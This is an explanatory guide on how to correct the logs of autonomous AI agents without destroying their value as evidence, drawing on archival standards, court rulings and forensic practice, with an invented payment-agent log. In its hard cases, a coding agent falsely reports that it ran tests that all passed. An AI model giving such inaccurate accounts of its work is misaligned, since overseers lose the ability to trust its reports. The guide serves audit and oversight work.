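# How to correct the logs of autonomous AI agents and keep them usable as evidence

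## What an agent's log records, and how it comes to be wrong

An autonomous AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent can also query a database, send an email, change a file or make a payment, and the result of each step shapes the next. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for the data that software emits about its own operation, defines an agent by whether its model has access to external tools and can plan and execute a task on its own. A tool is any other program the agent can use. The agent "calls" a tool by sending it arguments, such as an account number and an amount, and the tool sends back a result. Agents also hand parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents.

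Nobody watches every one of these steps as it happens, so people depend on an agent's log to find out afterwards what it did. Organisations keep the log, or oversight record, of what the agent received, did and reported so that people can check its work. Each entry describes one event, such as a tool call, a message or an approval. Investigators use logs to find out how an incident happened, and regulators and courts use them to decide who must answer for it. But logs contain errors, and a careless correction can do as much damage as the original error.

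### What the log holds, who writes it and who reads it

A full log of one run contains the prompts (the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the agent read), every tool call with its arguments and result, the approvals that humans gave or refused, and the agent's messages and final report. Many logs also keep the model's reasoning text, which is the working notes it writes before it acts. These notes show what the model wrote, but they are weaker evidence of why it acted. Logs also have fields for sorting and searching. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists a timestamp, identifiers for the trace (the linked entries of one run), the agent and the session, the type of operation, the rationale for the decision, and the outcome.

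Much of the content may be missing from the log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has optional fields for prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results. Logging software that follows the standard should leave out prompts and outputs unless someone turns on their recording, because the text is sensitive and often large. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and keeping only a reference to it in the log. The record of a single run can therefore be split between two places with different access rules, and an investigator needs access to both.

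Code around the model, rather than the agent itself, usually writes the log entries when a prompt goes in or a tool call goes out. Each machine then forwards its entries to a collector, a program that gathers them in one place. The agent's developer decides what this code can record, and the company that deploys the agent decides which parts of the code to switch on and how to protect the log. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their logs consistent. The custodian is the person or body responsible for keeping the log intact. This is often the deploying company, which may also have the most to lose from what the log shows.

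Engineers tend to read a log within days to find a fault, but auditors and lawyers may read the same entries years later. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, logs that support incident investigation for 30 to 90 days, and logs for audits and legal discovery for one to seven years. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems.

### When a record deserves trust

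Archivists distinguish a record's authenticity from its reliability. A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be, has a known origin and has not been tampered with, according to the *authenticity* entry in the dictionary of InterPARES Trust, an international research project on digital records. A record is reliable if it is a true account of the event it describes. *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records* (Duranti, 2001) says that a reliable record can stand for the facts it is about, and that its reliability depends on how complete its form is and how much control the organisation had over its making. The Society of American Archivists' *reliability* entry quotes Heather MacNeil, who adds a test that suits agents well: how close the observer and the recorder were to the facts. A payment service's reply does better on this test than the agent's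 closing message, "invoice paid", because the reply comes from the software that moved the money, while the message comes from a model that read the reply.

(Some archivists use "reliable" more narrowly, for a record that the right person made by the right procedure. The Society's entry points out that a record can pass this test and still be inaccurate.)

An authentic log entry can still be unreliable. If a machine's clock is wrong, for example, the log can perfectly preserve a false time. An entry can also be accurate but forged, as when an engineer writes a missing entry a week later and passes it off as an original.

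Integrity means that a record is complete and unaltered in all essential respects. InterPARES Trust treats it as one half of authenticity. The other half is identity, which covers who made the record, when, and as part of what action. Completeness is a matter of degree here, since the test is whether the record is intact "or, if not, what is missing". A log with a known gap is in better condition than one with an unnoticed gap.

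Engineers check integrity with a hash, a short value that a program computes from data. NIST, the US standards institute, likens it to a fingerprint of the file and says in its glossary that changing a single bit produces a completely different value. An investigator who has the hash from the day an entry was written can compute it again and compare the two values to see whether the entry has changed. The investigator can't tell from this comparison who made the change or whether the original entry was true. The check also fails if the person who altered the entry could replace the stored hash.

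Evidentiary value is how much a record can properly contribute to proving or disproving a fact in dispute. The Society of American Archivists' entry for *evidential value* gives much the same legal definition. A record's value depends on which fact is in dispute. An entry with the wrong time may be excellent evidence of how much an agent paid but poor evidence of whether the payment came before or after an approval.

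Courts also distinguish between admissibility, which is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence, and weight, which is how far whoever decides the facts believes it. In North Carolina, the judge rules only on admissibility and leaves weight and credibility to the jury, according to the UNC School of Government's *Preliminary Questions [Rule 104]*. Hawaii's version of Rule 104, which the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with a comment that it is identical to the federal rule, preserves each party's right to present evidence about weight and credibility to the jury. A court can admit a log from a machine with a faulty clock, and the other side can then use the clock to argue that the jury should not believe the log.

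### What an audit needs from the log

The general principle for agents is auditability, which means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during the run and after it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides this principle into conditions that an engineer can test. The paper starts with the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email. A day later, the recipient complains that the email gave away confidential information. The paper defines accountability as the goal of determining whether the agent complied with policy and who was responsible, auditability as the system property that makes this possible, and auditing as the work of doing it. It argues that a defensible verdict needs five things together, which it calls dimensions.

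| Dimension | The auditor's question | How a log can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows a database call, but neither the query nor the data that came back |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It shows an email going out, but not the blocked first attempt, the retry or the human approval |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the agent complied? | A rule demands approval before a tool call, and the log has no field for approvals |
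| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It shows agent B calling an outside service, but not that agent A gave B the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Anyone with access to the database can alter an entry without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues set out four levels of evidence integrity. At level 0 nothing protects the log, so someone can change an entry without detection. At level 1 the log is append-only, so people can add entries but cannot delete or reorder them. At level 2 hashes link the entries, so changing one breaks the links after it. At level 3 the system also digitally signs entries or batches of entries, and an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. The highest level seems to add little delay. In a test of 1,000 consecutive tool calls, a program that checked each call before execution and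 kept signed, hash-linked records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Yet only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any such protection, and none covered all five dimensions. They tested their own tool and have not yet fully audited a deployed system, so the framework is better used as a checklist than as a proven method.

When an auditor checks a log against a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval", there are three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues show that if the rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, the outcome is always the third, however many events the log contains. Most of the failures they describe involve missing information. A false field is in one way worse than a missing one, because the check returns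 a definite answer and nothing warns the auditor that it may be wrong.

### The common errors

A log entry can show the wrong time because the machine's clock was wrong. Suppose a server's clock is three minutes slow, and an agent deletes a file at 15:01, a minute after its user ordered it to stop. The log shows the deletion at 14:58, before the order. OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model* provides for two times on an entry: the time of the event by the clock of the machine where it happened, and the time at which the collecting software observed it. A large difference between them can expose a bad clock. But when OpenTelemetry's own code generates the entry, both times typically come from the same moment and are equal, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. When a system has room for only one time, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the source machine's.

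When a main agent and its sub-agent share one login, as they often do, the log names the main agent for queries that the sub-agent made. The log can also name the wrong model supplier, because one company's service can pass requests on to another company's model. The OpenTelemetry project asks that logging software record the supplier using the best information available to it, and accepts that the recorded name may differ from the actual supplier.

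**Duplicate and missing entries.** A machine that sends an entry and receives no confirmation may send it again, so one email appears as two. Entries go missing when a machine crashes before forwarding them, or when someone has set the system to keep only a sample. AWS lists errors-only logging among the common faults. Such a log might show the one file deletion that failed and none of the forty that succeeded. A missing entry is also hard to distinguish from an event that never happened. Nian and colleagues leave this as an open measurement problem, and suggest that systems may need to mark explicitly where each phase of a run begins and ends.

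**Truncation.** Prompts and outputs can exceed the storage system's size limits, and OpenTelemetry allows software to shorten them. A supplier's email might ask for payment but end with "please do not pay until we confirm the new account". If the last line is cut off, the log contains only the request for payment.

Some systems condense long exchanges to save space and store only the condensed version in the log. For example, the log may contain "Supplier confirmed the account" when the supplier wrote that it would confirm the account tomorrow. OpenTelemetry also lets a company's own code modify prompts and outputs before the logging software stores them, in which case the log presumably contains the modified text. There are good reasons to do this, such as removing private data, but the log then doesn't show what the model received.

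**A wrong automatic score.** Many companies use software, often another language model, to grade each run for quality or compliance. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, has its customers store these evaluations alongside the prompts and outputs. A grader might mark a run "complied with payment policy" even though the agent paid the wrong supplier. The log shows the grader's opinion in the same way as any other field.

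**Captured personal data and secrets.** An agent that looks up one customer's order may receive the customer's whole file, and the log keeps all of it. For this reason, OpenTelemetry attaches a warning to its prompt and output fields, and AWS counts personal data and login credentials in reasoning text among the common faults. The entry may be accurate in every detail, but the log should not contain the data.

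### Why neither leaving nor overwriting will do

An uncorrected error misleads whoever relies on the log next. An investigator who trusts a wrong name questions the wrong team, and a regulator who trusts a wrong time may find a violation that never occurred.

Replacing a wrong value in the log with the right one destroys evidence. A supervisor may have seen the wrong value on the screen before deciding not to intervene, and it may be the only sign of a faulty clock that affected other entries too. Once it is gone, nobody can test whether the new value is more accurate, and an outsider cannot tell an honest repair from a cover-up because both leave the same entry.

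Doubt alone can discredit a log. In the 1990s, a commission of inquiry into the deployment of Canadian forces to Somalia asked for the logs of the National Defence Operations Centre, a database of all message traffic reaching headquarters from forces abroad. Duranti recounts that the commission found empty entries and missing or duplicate serial numbers, and suspected tampering. Investigators later found no evidence of tampering but could not rule it out, because the centre had no standard procedures for the log, its security was ineffective, nobody had audited the system, and staff tended to bypass it. The commissioners concluded that the logs were not a reliable record, for themselves or for future researchers.

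### An invented log

In this invented example, a company's purchasing agent, P, pays a supplier's invoice for 48,200 euros on 14 September 2026. P runs on machine A. A sub-agent, Q, checks the invoice on machine B, and a human approves the payment through the same machine. Both machines send their log entries to a central collector, which numbers them in order of arrival.

| Entry | Machine | Time on the entry | Who the entry names | Event | Flaw |
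|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 09:12:58 | P | Receives the instruction to pay the invoice | None known |
| 2 | A | 09:13:05 | P | Looks up the related order; the log keeps the full result | Contains an access token and a customer's home address |
| 3 | B | 09:20:04 | Q | Takes over the checking of the invoice | Clock 412 seconds fast |
| 4 | B | 09:20:12 | Q | Compares the invoice with the order | Clock 412 seconds fast |
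| 5 | B | 09:20:23 | P | Confirms the supplier's bank account | Clock 412 seconds fast; Q did this, not P |
| 6 | B | 09:20:40 | Human approver | Approves one payment of 48,200 euros | Clock 412 seconds fast |
| 7 | A | 09:14:07 | P | Pays 48,200 euros to the supplier | Same as entry 8 except for the time |
| 8 | A | 09:14:09 | P | Pays 48,200 euros to the supplier | Same as entry 7 except for the time |
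| 9 | A | 09:15:39 | P | Marks the invoice as paid in the accounts | No entry for the 90 seconds before it |
| 10 | A | 09:15:46 | P | Reports the task complete | None known |

If a reader sorts the log by time, as most software does, P appears to pay, close the invoice and report the task complete before anyone checks the invoice or approves the payment. The approval is timestamped 6 minutes and 33 seconds after the first payment entry, so an automatic check of the rule "no payment without prior approval" would report a violation. Sorting by entry number puts the approval before the payments, but the numbers show only the order in which entries reached the collector, and a slow connection can change that order.

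Entries 7 and 8 could record the same payment twice, or two separate payments. If there were two, 96,400 euros left the company's account on an approval for half that sum. If the bank account is wrong, entry 5 leads investigators to P and to whoever configured it. In the ninety seconds before entry 9, there may have been a retry, an error message from the bank, or nothing.

Entry 2 may be entirely accurate, but it exposes an access token and a customer's home address. The token works much like a password, and anyone who can read the log can use it while it remains valid. The customer has no part in the dispute. However, the entry also shows which order P looked up before it paid, which an investigator will want to know.

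## Telling a correction from a falsification

Entry 5 of the invented log wrongly names agent P, instead of sub-agent Q, as the one that confirmed the supplier's bank account. The entry is therefore unreliable, but it is still authentic because machine B sent exactly this entry to the collector on 14 September. Anyone who opened the log that morning saw P's name. If a manager then suspended P and left Q running, overwriting the name would destroy the evidence that explains her decision.

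Duranti and Blanchette's *The Authenticity of Electronic Records* makes the creator of a record solely responsible for its reliability. The person who looks after a log afterwards can keep it authentic but cannot observe the event again, and can only add to the log. An amendment is a later entry that marks an original entry as wrong and records what people now believe and why. An annotation is a later note that adds context without marking the entry as wrong.

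### What archivists require when a record changes

The InterPARES project began in 1999 to work out how to keep electronic records authentic over the long term. Its *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) contains two lists of requirements. List A is for organisations that make records, and the more requirements an organisation meets, the stronger the presumption that its records are authentic. List B is for archives that take the records over, which must meet every requirement on the list before they can vouch for their copies. Six of the requirements across the two lists concern change.

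| Requirement | What it covers | Example from an agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 Identity and integrity | Each record carries its makers, dates and subject, the office that handled it, and signs of any annotations or technical modifications | Entry 5 keeps its number, machine and time, and links to any later note about it |
| A.2 Access privileges | Only people with the right authority can create, modify, annotate, move or destroy records, and an audit trail monitors them | The engineers who run agent P cannot edit its log |
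| A.3 Loss and corruption | The organisation has procedures to prevent, discover and correct both | Staff restore a damaged entry from a backup |
| A.7 Authoritative copy | Where several copies exist, procedures identify the official one | The company designates the collector's copy, not the file on machine B |
| B.2 Copying | The archive documents the date of copying, the person responsible, and the effects on form, content and use | A spreadsheet export comes with a note that it cuts off long prompts |
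| B.3 Description | The description of the records covers the changes they have undergone since their creation | A list of amendments accompanies the log |

InterPARES developed these requirements from studies of systems such as student records and patent databases, so they need some adaptation for agents. InterPARES uses "annotation" for any addition to a completed record, which would include an amendment. MacNeil's examples in *Providing Grounds for Trust II* include a date of receipt, a registration number, and a comment by someone handling the matter. A technical modification is a change in how a computer encodes or reproduces the record. A.2 lists modification among the actions that an organisation must control, but the attributes in A.1 have no place for a changed value, so an organisation that overwrites P with Q has nowhere to declare the change.

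"Correct" also has a narrow meaning in A.3. The procedures that InterPARES describes rebuild a record as it stood before a failure by applying the trail of later changes to a backup copy. They can repair an entry that a failing disk has garbled, but restoring entry 3 would bring back the same wrong time, because the time was already wrong when machine B wrote it.

ISO 15489-1, the international standard on records management, comes closest to a direct rule on changes. In its clause on integrity, ISO (2016) recommends that an organisation's policies specify what additions or annotations people may make to a finished record, in what circumstances, and who may authorise them. Any authorised annotation, addition or deletion should be "explicitly indicated and traceable".

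The rule that changes should be traceable applies to authorised changes, so a manager's permission for a silent edit doesn't satisfy it. The rule doesn't mention replacing one value with another, but a replacement is a deletion plus an addition, so on a natural reading both the old value and the new one should be traceable. The rule is a recommendation ("should"), and a company can ignore it unless a law, a contract or its own policy makes it binding.

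### The same message or the same bits

InterPARES and digital forensics (the examination of computer data for use as evidence) define "unaltered" differently. InterPARES considers an electronic record intact if its message is the same, even if some of its bits (the ones and zeros in storage) have changed. An authentic copy of an email may consist of the text alone, if the author, addressees, date and content are clear. A copy of a map has to keep its colours and the way it presents features, but the archive can store it in a different image format. Duranti and Blanchette even say that no electronic record is uncorrupted, because storage media decay and software becomes obsolete.

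Forensic examiners look for the same bits in the same order. Slides from ANRI (2021), Indonesia's national archives, illustrate why with three bits. If 101 becomes 110 and then 011, there are still two ones and one zero, but a computer that treats them as numbers reads 5, then 6, then 3. The note in the Society of American Archivists' *integrity* entry calls integrity a relative concept, so that faded ink reduces a record's integrity only a little, while a missing signature page reduces it a great deal. The entry also quotes Lynch (2000), who requires the same sequences of bits that existed when the object was created. However, the forensic definition of data integrity in *A Framework for Digital Heritage* (2010) allows for permitted change, because it rules out only modification "without proper authorization".

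The forensic view is right for the stored original. A program can compare bits without anyone judging which differences matter. The InterPARES test requires someone to decide what the message was, which gives a lot of discretion to a custodian who may be under investigation. Suppose the company moves its log to a new database that rounds times to the minute. Entries 7 and 8 now look identical, and the two seconds between them were one of the few clues to whether P paid once or twice. An accountant might well find the message unaltered, since the log still shows P paying the supplier at 09:14.

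For copies, InterPARES has the stronger argument. Exporting the log to a spreadsheet changes nearly every bit but no amounts or names, so a hash comparison would fail just as it would if someone had altered the payment. In *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics* (2009), Duranti calls authentication by digital signature "extreme" because the test fails if a single bit changes. She also draws on two Italian writers on forensics, Ghirardini and Faggioli, for the rule that anyone who offers a converted record as evidence must supply the original with it. A company that follows this rule can satisfy both camps by keeping the original bit for bit and documenting how each copy differs.

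### How courts correct their own records

Courts have had to distinguish honest corrections from falsifications in their own records. A court can issue a nunc pro tunc ("now for then") order to record something it did earlier but failed to write down. It cannot use the order to record something it should have done but didn't.

The leading recent example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Roman Catholic Archdiocese of San Juan, Puerto Rico v. Acevedo Feliciano* (2020). Employees of Catholic schools in Puerto Rico had sued over the loss of their pensions. On 6 February 2018 the Archdiocese moved the case to a federal court, arguing that it was connected to the pension trust's bankruptcy. The local court then had no power to act until the federal court sent the case back. The bankruptcy ended on 13 March, and the local court issued orders on 16, 26 and 27 March, including one that gave the Church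 24 hours to deposit $4.7 million. The federal court did not return the case until 20 August, but it declared its judgment effective as of 13 March. If that date had stood, the local court would have had power over the case when it issued the orders.

The Supreme Court held the orders void because nothing had happened in the federal court on 13 March, and a court "cannot make the record what it is not". The federal court had disclosed the backdating in its judgment, but disclosing it did not make the orders valid.

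The Supreme Court of the Philippines reached a similar result on different facts. In 2019 it allowed Mary Jane Veloso, a prisoner on death row in Indonesia, to testify in a Philippine trafficking case by answering written questions. After the decision became final, Indonesia proposed new conditions, including that its own attorney general conduct the questioning, and the Philippine government asked the court to add matching instructions to its decision. The court refused in *People of the Philippines vs. Maria Cristina P. Sergio* (Hernando, 2022). Indonesia had not yet proposed these conditions in 2019, so the judges had not left them out by accident, and adding them would have amended the decision rather than corrected a clerical error. Hernando quoted an older ruling that a court may make its record speak the truth, but not "what it did not speak but ought to have spoken".

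The Fifth Circuit (2025), a US federal appeals court, considered an error of the kind that may be corrected. The written judgment in a criminal case recorded a guilty plea to count one and a government motion to dismiss count two. The defendant had actually pleaded guilty to count two, and the government had moved to dismiss count one. The government conceded the mistake, and the court sent the case back under a rule that lets courts correct clerical errors at any time.

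Courts also differ in how much they reveal about a small correction. The errata sheet for the First Circuit's *Da Silva Borges v. Bondi* lists each change by page and line, such as replacing "Nationalization" with "Nationality" on page 13, line 7. In the Third Circuit's *Muniz v. United States of America* (2025), the judges replaced the whole opinion with an amended one and stated only that the changes were "strictly typographical", so readers have to compare the two versions to find them. The judges kept the deadline for requesting a rehearing at 14 days from the original opinion.

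The comparison between court orders and logs has a limit. Duranti distinguishes records that create an act, such as contracts, from records that give evidence of a completed act, such as receipts. A court order belongs to the first kind, while most log entries are more like receipts, and changing a receipt does not change the payment. An approval entry can be both if the payment software checks the log to see whether it may pay. Backdating such an entry is especially dangerous because it could create a permission that nobody gave.

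### A test to apply before changing a log

These rules can be combined into a test with six conditions. A change to a log is a correction if:

1. it concerns the record and not the event;
2. evidence supports it;
3. someone with authority has approved it;
4. readers of the log can see it;
5. the original entry stays recoverable;
6. it discloses when its author made it.

Two conditions for correcting a log come from the nunc pro tunc cases, in which a court enters an earlier decision late. A log can be corrected if it failed to show what happened, but not because events should have gone differently. The correction also needs evidence, just as a court can enter an earlier decision late only if it actually made that decision. If the evidence is gone, an honest amendment records the value as unknown.

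The authority criterion comes from ISO and requirement A.2. InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria* also requires a trusted custodian to show that it has no reason to alter the records or let others alter them. A company investigating its own agent can hardly show this, so its corrections need approval from someone who is not responsible for the agent's conduct.

ISO's rule on traceability requires changes to be visible and the original to be recoverable, because a note that "this entry has changed" is of little use to someone who can't find out what it said before. Duranti and Blanchette point out that an archive can show that no essential element of a record has changed only if it knows what the elements were at the start. They also report that, in the InterPARES case studies, most large databases in government and administration could not serve accountability purposes. The researchers'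 main concern was that many held only fluid data and no records. A log in an ordinary database that staff can update in place has the same weakness.

The date of the change matters because of *Acevedo Feliciano*, and because ISO defines an authentic record as one that its maker created at the stated time. A backdated amendment is therefore inauthentic even if everything in it is true. A reader also needs the date to judge the amendment's weight. The reader has less reason to question an amendment that an engineer wrote the day after the payment than one written the day after the auditor's letter arrived.

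The human approval in entry 6 is timestamped 09:20:40, but machine B's clock was 412 seconds fast, so the true time was 09:13:48, 19 seconds before the first payment entry. Because the correction clears the company of breaking its own rule on prior approval, an outsider will examine it closely. It meets the condition on record and event, since the approver did act before the payment and only the clock was wrong. To meet the other conditions, the company needs proof that the clock was 412 seconds fast, approval of the correction from outside the purchasing team, and a new, separately dated entry that refers to entry 6 and leaves it untouched.

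Now suppose entries 7 and 8 turn out to be two payments, and the approver says she would have approved both. Adding a second approval dated 14 September would be a falsification, even with her consent, a full explanation and a perfect copy of the original, because she approved only one payment. She can approve the other today, in an entry with today's date, and the log will correctly show that the payment was made before anyone approved it.

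A change can fail the test even if no one meant to deceive, as when an engineer in a hurry overwrites a wrong name with the right one. Intent matters mainly when courts decide on penalties.

### Hard cases

A coding agent finishes its run with the message that it ran the tests and they all passed, but the log contains no tool call that ran any tests. The log correctly records what the agent sent, and the developer who released the software may have relied on that message. Deleting or rewriting it would remove the best evidence that the agent gave a false report. The custodian should instead add an annotation such as "No entry shows a test run." Writing "The agent never ran the tests" would go too far, because the tool call may have happened and gone unrecorded. The custodian should amend the message only if the logging software garbled it, for example by cutting off "on the old version" at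 the end.

The same reasoning applies to a wrong score from an automatic grader. If the grader gave a run 2 out of 5 and a faulty program stored it as 5, the record is wrong and the custodian should amend it. If the grader itself gave 5 to a run that broke the payment policy, the log correctly records a bad judgment. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, argues that an auditing agent's finding is a claim, not ground truth, and needs the same scrutiny as the records it assesses. He suggests that such a finding include the records checked, the version of the policy, the result and the reasons. A new assessment with these details can be added next to the old score, which should remain because someone may have relied on it when deciding to let the agent keep its access to the bank.

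Replacing a logged prompt with the intended one may be the worst of these changes, though it looks harmless. Suppose an operator means to limit an agent to payments of 5,000 euros but types 50,000, and the agent pays 48,200 euros. Someone then sensibly corrects the agent's instructions, but also changes the logged prompt to 5,000 because that is what the company always meant. The log now shows an agent that defied a clear limit, which shifts blame from the operator who made the typing error to the agent and its developer. Editing the logged prompt is legitimate only if the logging software saved a different text from the one the agent received.

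Falsification can also happen by accident. If a log contains only a reference to an instruction file, anyone who updates the file changes what the log appears to show for every past run. InterPARES dealt with a similar problem with email distribution lists. If an organisation changed the names on a list, it had to keep the old version with the messages sent to those names and the new version with the later messages. A log that refers to an instruction file likewise needs to link each run to a fixed version of that file.

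InterPARES allows a record's bits to change only if the "articulation of the content" stays the same, so it doesn't support replacing a transcript with its summary. Even a good summary that preserves the message puts it in different words. The summary is a new record with a later date and a new author, often another language model. Once the transcript is gone, nobody can check the summary for mistakes. The summary can serve as an annotation while the transcript remains. If a company later deletes the transcript under its ordinary retention rules, the log should show the deletion as a disposal of records.

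Approvals are difficult because people tend to remember having given them. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, construct a case in which a person must approve a grant, a signed permission from a separate server, before a firm's agent emails an attachment to an outsider. For one email, the agent's log shows that someone's account clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no grant. Adding a grant number to the entry would be a falsification even if the user sincerely believes that she approved the email, because no grant existed. For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao and colleagues classify whether a grant existed as undecidable, and the log should leave that question open.

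### The problem of the hurried reader

A serious objection to keeping errors visible is that most people who open a log don't read it as carefully as an archivist would, so they may miss the corrections. An on-call engineer might sort the entries by time, see a payment before its approval, and shut the agent down without reading the amendment at the bottom. A program that checks the log for violations may ignore amendments too. A wrongly named colleague can come under suspicion every time someone searches for the incident. ISO 15489-1 supports this objection because it requires an authoritative record to be useable as well as intact, meaning that people can find, present and interpret it within a reasonable time.

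The answer is to separate what the system stores from what it displays. Duranti distinguishes a stored record from a manifested one, the form that appears on a screen. One stored record can have several manifestations, and the organisation decides which of them is official. A log viewer can therefore apply the amendments to the original entries and show the engineer a corrected sequence in which the approval comes before the payment. It shows a mark next to the corrected time, and one click brings up the original time, 09:20:40, along with the reason for the change and its date. InterPARES describes a compatible design, in which users receive only copies and the filed record never leaves the file.

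The corrected view has to be the default, or readers in a hurry will not see it. The marks also have to remain when someone exports the log or pastes part of it into an email, and in practice they often won't. The results of automatic checks should show which version was used, since the rule on prior approval is violated only under the original times. Some originals, such as entry 2, which contains an access token and a home address, should not be available to every reader at a click.

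## Preserving the original before anything is changed

An amendment to entry 6 leaves the original time, 09:20:40, in place for others to check, but they can only check it if the entry still exists. Logs are often lost because machines delete old entries to free space, suppliers erase their copies on a schedule, or engineers reset a faulty machine before anyone has copied its files. So the custodian has to secure the log as it stands, errors included, before anyone works out what an entry should have said.

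The methods for preserving original logs come from police and forensic work. ACPO (2012), the former association of UK police chiefs, set out principles for digital evidence that a UK standards board judged still current in a 2021 review. SCL's *Computer forensics and the ACPO guide* reproduces them. Under these principles, nobody should change data that a court may later rely on, and anyone who has to access the original must be competent to do so and able to explain the effects. Investigators should also record everything they do to the evidence so that an independent person can examine it. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), distinguishes collection, which means gathering physical devices, from acquisition, which means copying a defined set of data. Agents' logs mostly sit on rented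 servers, so copying the data is usually the only option.

### When the duty to preserve begins

In US federal courts, a party has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which can be long before anyone files one. A supplier's threat to sue would normally trigger this duty, and an internal report that an agent may have paid the same invoice twice might too. Other countries have different rules, and tax or employment law can require a company to keep records even when there is no dispute.

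The company then issues a legal hold, which instructs its staff and suppliers to stop deleting anything that may be relevant. Courts can penalise a company that fails to keep evidence after the duty to preserve it has begun, but a hold cannot recover what has already been deleted. According to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, OpenAI had a 30-day retention policy for paying customers' API outputs before a court intervened in 2025. Under a similar policy, the model provider's copy of the 14 September run would be deleted around 14 October. If the supplier's lawyer wrote on 20 October, the hold would come about six days too late. Machine B's debugging logs would be deleted by 28 September if the company followed AWS's suggestion to keep such logs for 7 to 14 days.

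Retention periods depend on the product and the contract, and providers change them. Under some business contracts, the provider keeps no prompts or outputs. A custodian should find out each provider's current period before anything goes wrong, and treat the shortest one as the deadline for preserving records. It's safer to start preserving as soon as someone seriously questions an entry than to wait for a lawyer to decide whether the legal duty to preserve has begun.

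The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic examiners, advises investigators to ask a cloud provider to preserve data even when they don't know whether it is at risk of being lost. Its *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Acquisition, Preservation, and Analysis* cites a US statute that requires providers to comply when law enforcement asks. A private company has no such power, so its contract with the provider should give it the right to demand that data be preserved.

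### From stopping deletion to sealing a copy

Suppose that on the morning of 15 September an automatic check reports agent P's payment as a violation of the rule on prior approval. The company's records manager, who is not responsible for the purchasing team, takes charge of the log.

She begins by switching off automatic deletion on both machines, the collector, and the backups. She also asks the engineers to leave machine B's clock alone until someone has recorded how far off it is, because resetting it would destroy the simplest evidence of the error.

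Next she lists every place that may hold a copy or a separate record of the same events.

| Place | What it may hold | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Machines A and B | Entries as first written, and system messages | Whether machine A wrote the payment entry once or twice |
| Collector | All ten entries, numbered | The order in which entries arrived |
| Model provider | Prompts and outputs for P and Q | What the models received and wrote, perhaps including the 90 seconds before entry 9 |
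| Payment service and order database | Their own records of P's calls | Whether the money moved once or twice |
| Backups | Earlier copies of the log | Whether anyone has changed an entry since the backup |

SWGDE recommends collecting all the independent sources for an event, to confirm that they agree or find where they differ. This guards against relying on a single copy that is incomplete or altered.

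The export comes next, and it has to include the metadata (data about each entry, such as its number, machine, trace identifier and time zone). If the log only refers to prompts or instruction files, the export also needs those files, in the versions that the agents used. SWGDE warns that providers' customer export tools may return less than the provider would hand over under a legal order. The creation date on an exported file may be the date of the download, and some providers store times in their own local zone. An unlabelled shift of one hour could hide machine B's much smaller error of 412 seconds. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), NIST's guidance for people who store evidence, recommends saving the format that contains the most data. If only one company's software can read that format, it suggests also keeping a copy in an open format.

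The records manager then has a hash computed for each exported file. Guttman and colleagues warn that someone may change the evidence before it is hashed, and hashing immediately after the export leaves little time for this. A newer algorithm such as SHA-256 is safer than MD5 or SHA-1, which allow a manipulator to prepare two versions of a file with the same hash. Guttman and colleagues also warn that someone may replace the hash itself, so the company has to keep it where the people who handle the evidence cannot alter it. They consider an email sufficient for this purpose.

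In this case the records manager emails the company's outside auditor a single hash of the whole export. A hash of the whole log at one moment, held by someone who does not control the log, is called a checkpoint. It lets the auditor detect any later change, but not one made between the payment and the export a day later. Separate hashes for each file also help, because if a disk error corrupts one file, the others still match their hashes.

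One copy now goes into sealed storage, where nobody can change it and few people can read it, with a backup at another site in case of fire. If the company encrypts the copy, it has to make sure someone can still find the key years later. An unplugged solid-state drive is a poor choice, since Guttman and colleagues say it stores data dependably for less than a year.

Investigators work only on a second copy. They can sort it, filter it and write notes in it without risk to the original, and if they damage it they can make another. A copy with the same hash is identical to the original, so Guttman and colleagues see no reason for a court to prefer one over the other.

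### The custody record

The chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. The records manager starts the custody record when she takes her first action, because people writing from memory tend to leave things out. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection* (version 2.0, a draft for public comment as of June 2025) calls for a description or unique identifier of the evidence, the date and time of receipt, every transfer, and the identity of each person who took possession. It also recommends noting the software used, the number and names of the files, and their hashes.

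A custody record for the invented log might look like this. The times come from a clock that the records manager checked against a public time service. She shortens the hashes here to their first four and last four characters.

| Line | Date and time | Person | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 Sept, 09:40 | I. Brandt, records manager | Opened this record and suspended deletion on machines A and B, the collector and the backups | Until now the log was in ordinary use, and four engineers could edit entries on the collector |
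| 2 | 15 Sept, 10:05 | I. Brandt | Sent hold requests to the model provider and the payment service | Awaiting replies |
| 3 | 15 Sept, 10:20 | T. Osei, security engineer | Photographed machine B's clock next to the public time service, without resetting it | Item 1, hash 20be…4d17 |
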